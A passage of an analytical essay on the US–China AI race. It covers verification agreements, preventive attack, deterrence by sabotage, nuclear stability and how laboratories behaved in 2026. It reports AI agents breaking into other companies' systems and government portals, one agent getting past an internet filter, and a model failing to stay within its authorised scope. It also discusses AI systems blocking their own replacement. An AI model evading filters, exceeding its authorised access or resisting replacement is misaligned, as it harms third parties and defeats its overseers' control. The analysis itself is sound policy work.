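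Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, which would take it far past all of these dates. But Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, and Plan A would control it. Chips at an audited site are hard to use for a secret programme, but a country that expelled the inspectors could use all of them openly, and the more chips it had by then, the less time its rival would have to respond. So Gan's result is a strong argument against pausing research while building data centres as fast as before, and a weaker one against an agreement that also limits chips.

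Evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the baseline cost no agreement could start. If the two countries have equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't enough to win. If winning takes a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts 12.4 months, but if six months' worth is enough, it never starts. Trying to overtake the United States before negotiating could therefore leave China with a less stable agreement, and selling China more advanced chips could have the same effect.

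The dates depend heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. In one sensitivity test, the governments assume, like the rest of the model, that a race carries an 80% risk. The leader would then rather wait than answer a secret programme by racing, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat works only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and by month 10.4 the agreement costs too much to maintain. If an unrestrained takeoff carries a 25% risk instead, the agreement's advantage over racing is too small to justify the cost of monitoring beyond the first few days. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement lasts 5.3 months.

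These tests show that greater fear of catastrophe doesn't always make an agreement easier to keep. It makes mutual restraint more valuable, but it also makes resuming the race a less believable punishment. Gan's game covers one round of decisions at a time. Renewing the agreement repeatedly could help, since each country would then have future rounds to lose. The game also leaves out false alarms, which would make agreement harder.

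### Cheating, enforcement and politics

Plan A's supporters call it *trustless*, meaning that neither side has to believe the other's promises. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the two governments would still have to trust the declarations of how many chips each had at the start, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the bodies that settle disputes, and each other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman also notes that AI Futures Project's own assessment lists much of the core work on verification as not started or not on track.

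This criticism is right about the word *trustless*, but an agreement can work without meeting that standard. It has to make cheating a worse bet than complying, which in Gan's example requires a 32% chance of detection. The criticism of the timetable is harder to answer. Governments can count chips now, but they can't yet reliably tell what a rival's chips are computing, and a crisis may leave them less time than the one or two years the equipment requires.

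Somebody also has to decide what counts as a violation. A missing shipment of chips could be theft, an accounting error or the beginning of a secret programme. If inspectors wrongly reported a violation in 1% of months, and each report permanently ended the agreement, a five-year agreement that nobody violated would have a 45% chance of ending by mistake. A milder response, such as extra inspections followed by a temporary restart, would make the agreement more durable but would also give a cheat more time.

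Others object to how much the plan would reveal. In *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member says full openness about research would be very hard to achieve, because the world's most valuable companies would have to give up their trade secrets and the United States would have to give up much of its lead. The staff member expects a more limited system in which outside auditors, but not the public, see the research. For two rival states, that would reduce how much openness helps hidden sites, but both governments would have to accept the same auditors.

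Critics have also compared tracking every advanced chip to a global surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls this one of the most common objections to Plan A and replies with a story about a Washington insider who grew tired of proposing ordinary regulation to technology people and hearing that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. The reply is fairly convincing for large data centres, which a few companies own and governments already regulate, but it would be much less convincing if dangerous systems came to run on ordinary computers. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

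The plan also assumes that political leaders will come to share its authors' view of AI. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a government convinced of the danger might take over its AI companies, and that a lasting agreement with China may be incompatible with private ownership. Nationalisation could make domestic compliance easier to enforce, but it would also make the companies' engineers state employees whom the government could order to keep quiet.

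Friedman's deeper objection is that verification can't give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders, technology and relative power change. A country that is catching up may decide it no longer needs the agreement to avoid defeat. Inspectors would see it leave, but the other country would then have to choose between racing, which it had agreed was too dangerous, and accepting defeat. A government that finds both unacceptable may consider sabotaging its rival's data centres.

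## Strategic stability and preventive attack

A state that expects to lose a race can try to stop its rival by force while it still has the strength. *Strategic stability* is a condition in which no rival power gains by attacking first or by rushing its arms programme. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a rough version of it during the Cold War, because either could still have destroyed the other after suffering a surprise attack. AI could upset such a balance by giving one state weapons that prevent any retaliation. The balance could also fail before those weapons exist, if another state expects them and attacks first.

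In a *preventive attack*, a state strikes because it expects to be much weaker later. In a *pre-emptive attack*, it strikes because it thinks its enemy is about to attack. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967 is usually given as an example of pre-emption, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" for both, but the remedies differ. In a crisis, a state can calm an enemy that fears imminent attack by standing its forces down, but this does little to calm a preventive attacker, which fears how strong the state will become.

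*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents five views of how an AI race could affect relations between powers. In one, the political scientist Karl Mueller considers preventive attack the most relevant route from the race to war. He argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than the actual rate of progress. A state in the lead might also attack to keep its rivals from catching up. But China's leaders may not want to attack American AI projects if they plan to follow closely and copy the results, since an attack would destroy research they hope to use.

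### The commitment problem

War is wasteful, so two states should usually be able to find a division of the stakes that both prefer to fighting. They may still fight because a rising state can offer generous terms today but cannot bind itself to honour them once it is stronger. The political scientist James Fearon explained this *commitment problem* in 1995, and Robert Powell later developed the argument.

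Suppose a declining state and its rising rival divide stakes worth 1 in each period. If the declining state fights now, it secures 0.4 of the stakes in this period and every later one. If it waits, its rival can offer it everything in this period, but from the next period on the rival will be strong enough to take everything. Over two periods, fighting is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth up to 1, so the rival can offer enough to prevent an attack. Over three periods, fighting is worth 1.2 and waiting is still worth at most 1, so the declining state attacks.

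| Periods | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can bring | Share of later stakes the rival would have to guarantee for peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | None |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1 | 33% |

Both states in this example have accurate beliefs. If the war also leaves the rising state with 0.4 per period, splitting the stakes equally would give each state 1.5 over three periods, compared with 1.2 from war. The declining state still attacks because the rising state would have no reason to keep sharing after the first period.

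Patience makes a declining state more willing to attack, although it also helps to sustain a mutual slowdown. If the contest goes on indefinitely and the declining state values each period at a fraction p of the one before, it attacks when p is above 0.6.

### Faster research and sudden shifts in power

Peace is much easier to keep when a state loses power gradually. In the three-period case, suppose fighting is worth 0.4 per period to the declining state if it starts now, 0.2 if it starts in the second period and nothing in the third. Its rival can keep the peace by offering 0.8 now and 0.4 in the second period, which together match the 1.2 from fighting now. The total loss of power is the same, but the declining state is still strong enough in the second period to enforce its share. Over ten periods, its decline would have to take at least six equal steps for peace to hold.

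Rival governments need time to notice a change in power and agree on new terms. If that takes six months, and a shift in power would take two years at the unaided pace of research, they have time to adjust four times. If AI triples the pace, the shift takes eight months and they can adjust only once before it is complete. Faster research also turns a lead of the same number of months into a larger capability gap, so the shift is larger as well as more sudden.

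A credible promise to share the gains could prevent the attack. Over three periods, a guarantee of 10% of the later stakes would be enough. If AI made those stakes ten times as large, and war would prevent that growth, a guarantee of 1% would be enough. A rising state could easily give up this share, so the obstacle is making the promise credible.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney finds it hard to imagine how the United States could make a promise beforehand that would still bind it once it had a decisive advantage. He raises the possibility of building the promise into American AI systems, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He expects the United States to be reluctant to do this. That reluctance would be reasonable, because a system that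 stops its makers from replacing it is close to what people mean by loss of control. A more modest hope is that even a state certain to win might prefer trade to the trouble of domination.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use its lead to dominate others or lose control of a system that could threaten everyone. The sabotage could range from covert interference to open attack. Since every power can make the same threat, none can safely bid for dominance, in the paper's view. It calls this condition *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any attacker would itself face ruin.

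In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in reply to critics. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research and development. They want states to discuss red lines, agree on a ladder of increasingly serious responses, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation. Verification would gradually replace spying. They argue that sabotage threats will exist anyway and that these measures would make them less dangerous.

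Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave like this from the recommendation that they should. He breaks the prediction into three premises, with China as the state that is behind. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance on China then acting to prevent this, and a 60% chance on the United States then backing down. The product is about 25%. These probabilities are personal judgements. The second premise also holds only if attacks delay American development by at least six months, so the estimate largely excludes cases where the threat of attack is enough by itself.

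Critics doubt that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) counts as deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line, a threat, and a credible commitment to carry it out, and that the current proposal falls short. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that AI research has no event equivalent to a nuclear attack, which is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation.

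### Seeing the moment to act

A state has to recognise a rival's bid for dominance before it can sabotage it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. New algorithms may matter as much as chips and are much harder to see, which is a problem for spies as well as treaty inspectors. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 relied on algorithmic advances and reportedly surprised senior American policymakers. Research also takes place at many sites, and progress may come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to interpret. The spying needed to track this progress could itself raise tensions, because a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up.

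Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing scheme, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. It might also miss a new model design until it is too late to act. Acting too late looks so much worse than attacking by mistake that a state could rationally launch mistaken attacks often.

For example, suppose a state loses 100 if it ignores a real bid for dominance and 20 in retaliation if it attacks, whether or not the bid was real. If attacks always succeed, it should attack whenever it thinks a bid is more than 20% likely. Now suppose that its rival has a 5% chance of making a bid, and that the state's spies raise an alarm in 90% of cases where there is a bid and 10% of cases where there isn't. After an alarm, a bid is about 32% likely, so the state should attack even though about two out of three alarms are false.

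The rival can do the same calculation. If it expects an attack based on a false alarm, it may strike first, so one state's motive for preventive attack can give the other a motive for pre-emptive attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They say most projections put months or years between full automation of research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid.

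Their reply explains the source of the fear convincingly, but its case for the remedy is less convincing. Governments that adopted sabotage as a doctrine would prepare for it and expect it from each other, which could make them quicker to act on a doubtful report. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a rival has crossed the proposed red line, since the best evidence of how much research a laboratory has automated is in its own records. Delaney adds that a leader could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war, though he thinks an uncertain threat might still slow the leader down.

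### What an attack would destroy

Data centres are the obvious targets for a preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings whose size and heat make them hard to put underground. Automated research makes these buildings more important, because an attack on them would stop the AI systems doing the research as well as their experiments.

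An attack on hardware leaves the victim's knowledge intact, including its algorithms. If a country lost two thirds of its chips but its algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient every year, after 12 months it could do as much as it did before the attack. Unless the country replaced the lost chips in the meantime, recovery would probably take longer, because finding better algorithms also takes chips. Either way, one attack only delays the country, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists whether states could repeat the sabotage as an open question.

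The number of targets is another difficulty. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls a critique in which he and two colleagues at RAND argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A smaller operation might still delay a leading project, but the rival's other laboratories would carry on.

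*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that deterrence by sabotage also requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them. Protecting models against theft by foreign spies, as Amodei and others want, also makes it harder for those spies to see what a laboratory is doing. Delaney accepts that someone who prefers mutual sabotage to an American race should therefore not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity.

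Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour deterrence over racing, recognise that if AI makes projects resistant to covert sabotage, the only remaining threat is an open military attack. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

### Retaliation and escalation

A threat deters a state only if ignoring it leaves the state worse off than obeying it. The RAND critics pointed out that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival sabotages it. If those losses are equal, the state may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails. Suppose success is worth 10, losing the programme either way is worth 0, and sabotage has an 80% chance of succeeding. Racing is then worth 2 on average, compared with 0 for halting. To deter the state, a successful attack would have to do more than 2.5 in damage beyond the loss of the programme.

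Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. It could steer the rival away from the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated research, and make it spend money on protection instead of progress. If the rival carried on, other states would at least know its intentions. A halt may also be worth more than 0 if the other side halts as well, because each state then avoids the risk that its rival will win the race or lose control of its AI.

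They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because a state would sabotage a dangerous project before it succeeded. The threat would therefore not depend on the ability to hit back, or even on the victim knowing who was responsible. Their example is American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States, China and Russia all do. A closer precedent is the American debate over attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964. The United States decided against an attack, even though China was much weaker then than it is now.

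Delaney thinks retaliation could result from an ordinary misunderstanding. AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that its owner might see an attack on it as the start of a wider war. But he expects China to begin with limited measures, which would leave time for talks. If China also offered to restrain its own AI development, the United States could accept a joint slowdown without simply giving in. Graduated responses work best if both governments want a way out, and less well if either thinks backing down now would leave it helpless later.

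Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that the analogy between deterrence by sabotage and mutual assured destruction is wrong because the two work in opposite ways. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires both sides to stay ready to strike first and to judge from uncertain intelligence when to do it.

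### AI and nuclear deterrence

Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, doubts that AI could shift power between nuclear states as much as these arguments assume. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state could escape nuclear deterrence only by destroying practically all of its enemy's weapons in one attack or by building an almost perfect defence. He thinks neither is likely, however capable the AI is.

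A disarming attack must be extremely reliable to succeed. If an enemy has 200 separate nuclear weapons and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them is about 13%. For a 90% chance of complete success, the attack would have to be about 99.95% reliable against each weapon. The attacker could not rehearse it against the real enemy, and a defender can add decoys, move weapons, or choose routes at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict.

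The calculation treats each weapon separately, but a flaw in the command system could disable many at once. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Any loss of communications would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Fearon also questions how much power an AI-driven economic boom would bring. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very risky to invade. In his view, nuclear weapons changed great-power conflict from a contest of strength into one that the side willing to run the greater risk can win, so a state far behind in AI can still compete.

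If he is right, the declining state has less incentive to attack preventively. In the three-period case, suppose a secure nuclear force guarantees that state 0.2 of the stakes in each later period. Waiting is then worth up to 1.4, more than the 1.2 from fighting. Fighting another nuclear power would also be worth much less than 0.4 per period, because the state could lose cities.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole access to superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence. They worry less about any particular weapon than about how fast such a state could keep inventing new ones. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives an example. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, sensing would be 50 years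 beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, so such progress could weaken the most secure part of the American nuclear force.

This case is hypothetical, and the paper lists when and how much AI will speed up military science as an open question. Fearon would also point out that turning an idea into factories, equipment and trained crews takes time. He notes that if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively.

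Fearon makes a strong case that a state could not be confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear enemy, but his case is weaker for the years when old defences are failing and new ones are not ready. He accepts that countermeasures depend on politics and organisation, and that a race to restore deterrence could be costly and dangerous. Mueller adds that believing a disarming attack is possible could provoke a war even if it is not. A leader who wrongly thought that their own nuclear submarines would be useless in two years would have the same motive to attack early as one who was right.

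### Whether faster development would be safer

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, argues that the long, uncertain approach to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. States can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend, so they assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty about each other led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises. A faster approach, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress, would shorten this period. She also expects AGI to help by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Two states whose forecasts agreed even roughly would be less likely to blunder into war.

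Suppose, to illustrate her argument about time, that the risk of war through misjudgement is 0.5% a month. The total risk is then about 45% over ten years and 26% over five. But if halving the period doubles the monthly risk, the total over five years is still about 45%. Speed therefore reduces the total risk only if it does not make each month much more dangerous. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, thinks it does. He argues that the Cold War powers needed a long time to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence, and the contacts that made them work, while AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

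Openness is also hard to maintain in a fast race. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose to one that doesn't, and suggests small, verifiable steps. She assumes that outsiders can see test results and the scale of computing power, but commercial secrecy already hides some of the most useful evidence.

Better information could prevent wars that begin because one side misjudges the other, but it would not prevent every war. In the three-period case, both states know everything and still fight. Clear evidence that a rival was about to pull far ahead might even lead a state to attack sooner. Kreps's proposal therefore needs a way to make the loser's future tolerable as well as predictable.

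### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes to do this without threats of sabotage, through an approach he calls *Resilient Equilibrium*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and show restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI programmes and about accidents and misuse, and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and wider society harder to damage, with stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, spare capacity and plans for recovery.

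He does not expect the promises to be enough on their own, given how little the two governments trust each other. The proposal depends much more on his belief that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that discoveries will take years to become weapons or products. No state would then gain dominance over the rest in a single moment. In the worked case, this would mean that power shifts slowly enough for the two states to keep adjusting their terms.

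That belief is plausible for now, because published estimates still put the research loop below the point where it would accelerate by itself, but it would become much less plausible if the loop passed that point. Mazarr also reports that neither government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and that Chinese experts see a gradual contest over who puts AI to better use. But Chow reports a belief in both countries that whoever comes first will lead permanently. This view could spread among military planners, who might then not be reassured even if progress were actually gradual.

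Resilience would help even then. In the false-alarm example, a state attacked after an alarm that was only 32% likely to be right. If protection made the attack fail half the time, the state would need to be more than 40% sure that the alarm was right before attacking, so it would wait. Protection can also prevent an attack in the three-period case. If it reduced the value of fighting from 0.4 to 0.2 per period, an attack would be worth 0.6, while waiting would be worth up to 1.

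Hendrycks and Khoja warn against the same kind of protection, because a state is free to bid for dominance if no one can disrupt its AI projects. The two proposals differ on whether an attack on a harmless project is a greater danger than a dangerous project that nobody can stop. Mueller adds the practical objections that a state has to pay for most defences in advance and that an enemy can look for whatever remains unprotected.

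Making AI projects resilient to attack could itself provoke an attack during the transition. If the United States announced that its AI projects would be safe from attack within two years, a Chinese attack could work only before then. For a government that already feared permanent defeat, the effort to protect the projects would create the same incentive to attack early as the AI lead itself.

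## How laboratories and governments have behaved under competition

Models of racing predict that competitors will drop safety measures that put them behind, keep those that barely slow them down, and ask for rules that bind everyone. Laboratories and governments made enough decisions in 2026 to compare with that prediction. Their actions are stronger evidence than the reasons they gave, because a company can blame its rivals when it wants to relax a rule, or describe the repair of a faulty system as restraint. It helps to ask what the laboratory or government gave up with each decision, and whether the decision would have made sense without rivals.

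### Anthropic ties pausing to its lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

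This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the condition refers to rivals. It also matches *Racing to the Precipice*, where the best team takes only as much care as its lead allows. If every laboratory adopted such a rule and counted three months as a significant lead, a leader two months ahead would carry on. With a four-month lead it would pause, but its followers would not, since none of them has a lead. The rule could therefore bind at most one laboratory at a time, and none when the race was close, which is when corner-cutting is greatest in the models.

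Competition may not fully explain the change. A pledge to pause is hard to apply when people disagree about which safeguards are adequate, and a company without competitors might have replaced it for that reason. The new version relies on published roadmaps and risk reports that outsiders can check. When METR reviewed the August report, for example, it could recalculate Anthropic's figure for research acceleration. But Anthropic could have published the reports and kept the pledge, so the benefit of outside checks explains why it added the reports better than why it dropped the pledge.

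Anthropic has slowed down since then without being obliged to, but its six-week training delay in November used up little of its lead.

### OpenAI stops, restarts and stops again

OpenAI's conduct in August and September looks like evidence against the models of racing. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The two-week pause covered training meant to prepare its latest AI models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, it began rolling out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

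On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported, citing OpenAI's account. OpenAI halted that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead tied the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the agents also broke into an Australian government portal. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

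OpenAI's stated reasons for the pauses concerned its own agents. The pauses also hurt its competitive position, since it abandoned a release in a field where the leaders are a few months apart, so it was not racing regardless of the consequences.

But the models predict that competitors will neglect harm that falls mostly on others, not every danger. OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the problem, because few customers would give their passwords to an agent that breaks into other companies' computers.

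The company also had a legal reason to pause. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an investigation into several AI companies. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. A company in that position might pause to limit its liability. A laboratory that gave up a competitive advantage over a danger that had not yet embarrassed it would be stronger evidence of restraint.

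### Anthropic's paused training and security work

Anthropic had similar trouble. Both companies disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also moved staff to security work.

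Liability and product quality could also explain these pauses. The move to security is even harder to count as restraint, because protecting models from theft also protects the company's lead. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both cut back some training in the same summer, each lost less ground to the other than it would have by cutting back alone. They could have done this without any agreement, since both had been testing similar agents in similar ways and had discovered that the agents could escape.

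### Rival chief executives ask for restraint

Within a day of Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Rivals who call for a common limit while continuing to compete are behaving much as models of racing predict.

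Martin also describes a collective fatalism in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. Someone who is sure that others will build superintelligence is far past the 65% threshold in the worked stag hunt example, even if they would much prefer that nobody built it.

Others suspect the companies' motives. Chow notes that when Anthropic called in June for "the option" of a temporary global pause, critics dismissed the call as marketing hype. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep competitors out. But AI stocks fell after the September statements, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that safety concerns would delay his company's share listing. Neither suspicion fits these events very well, though a firm might accept a temporary fall in value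 in exchange for lasting protection from new competitors.

Pressure from employees is another possible cause. Days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, then echoed the claim. A chief executive has a reason to respond when the company's best researchers give such warnings, whatever competitors are doing.

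Meta was less enthusiastic. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded much more worried in a November essay described in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself without limits. He thinks a good outcome is possible but "likely involves the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions" from those it is taking now. Like the September statements, the essay calls for collective action and doesn't commit Meta to act alone.

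The September statements have done more to bring in outside evaluators than to slow anyone down. Anthropic committed to having evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An agreement on speed is legally risky because deals between rivals to hold back their products may violate competition law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. Laboratories that want a common limit may therefore need a government to impose it.

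### What the spending figures can show

Spending on safety would be a better test than statements, which a laboratory can make without changing what it does. Anthropic reported using about 6% of its research computing power for safety in a sample week in July 2026, close to the 5% that Gan assumes for racing laboratories. But one week at one company can't show whether competition has lowered the share. That would require the same measurement over several years, preferably from several laboratories. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, and work that makes agents follow instructions more reliably could be classed as either safety research or product development.

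In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, over four years. This fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. If OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold a year, as the computing power used in training has, the whole amount would equal 5% of the total after one year and about 1.3% after two.

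OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment research team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he resigned that it had at times struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". This is direct testimony that commercial work crowded out safety work, although it comes from one side of a dispute and Leike soon joined a competitor, Anthropic.

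Comparing companies by the percentage of staff who work on safety can also mislead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* puts DeepSeek's headcount at one twentieth of Anthropic's at the end of 2025. If each company assigned 6% of its staff to safety, Anthropic would have 20 times as many people working on it. Whether DeepSeek would need as many depends on how dangerous its models are and how much it can learn from safety research that others publish.

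### Washington's refusal to slow down

Donald Trump has repeatedly refused to slow AI development. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that need careful oversight.

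Rivalry with China seems to be only one of Trump's reasons for opposing AI regulation. In the autumn, he argued that the United States could not risk losing its lead. In Shenzhen, he talked about rules that would destroy the technology's "tremendous potential", an objection that applies with or without a rival. If China were his only reason, he should be more interested than he seems to be in an international limit that also bound China. He should also want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands, yet his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China under licence.

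The administration has since tightened its chip policy. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. This mixture of controls and exceptions suggests that trade and a general dislike of regulation influence American policy alongside the race. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American economic output next year, so Trump would have an economic reason to avoid a slowdown even if no other country had an AI industry.

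People who want the United States to widen its lead often say that a larger lead would make the country comfortable with slowing down. On a recent trip to Washington, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the obstacle is partly psychological. Chinese models have consistently scored below American ones in evaluations over the past year, but people keep finding other reasons to think China is about to catch up.

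Qian examines several of China's apparent advantages in AI. China trains many researchers, but of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips. China's large population doesn't give its laboratories better training text, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and laboratories in both countries train their models mostly on the same, largely Western, internet.

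These are good reasons to doubt that China could use a modest American slowdown to overtake through talent, electricity or data. They are less reassuring about copying and theft, which let a follower benefit from the leader's resources as well as its own. But if Qian is right that the fear persists whatever the measurements show, a bigger lead won't make Washington willing to use it to improve safety.

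Some American politicians disagree with the president. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would require stronger risk management and outside evaluation, and Illinois has passed a law on safety audits. In June, Trump himself ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before their release, apparently because of their cyber abilities. He may therefore accept oversight of dangers he can already see, even though he rejects a slowdown.

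### Is China racing towards self-improving AI?

Several Chinese companies say publicly that they want AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes two developers besides Xiaomi's Luo Fuli. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". According to a Bloomberg columnist in Mint, Qian has argued that many Westerners underestimate China's progress, partly because its researchers use different terms for the work.

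Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese developers' models were advanced enough to run into the risks that Americans were debating, and said that the developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too. He also acknowledged the need for balance. His argument resembles Amodei's view that researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of 2023. Faster development would suit Huawei, which sells AI chips, but Xu didn't mention beating the United States in making his argument.

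Competition within China may explain much of the hurry. The same column cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models. A company facing that much domestic competition would have reason to work fast even if every American laboratory stopped.

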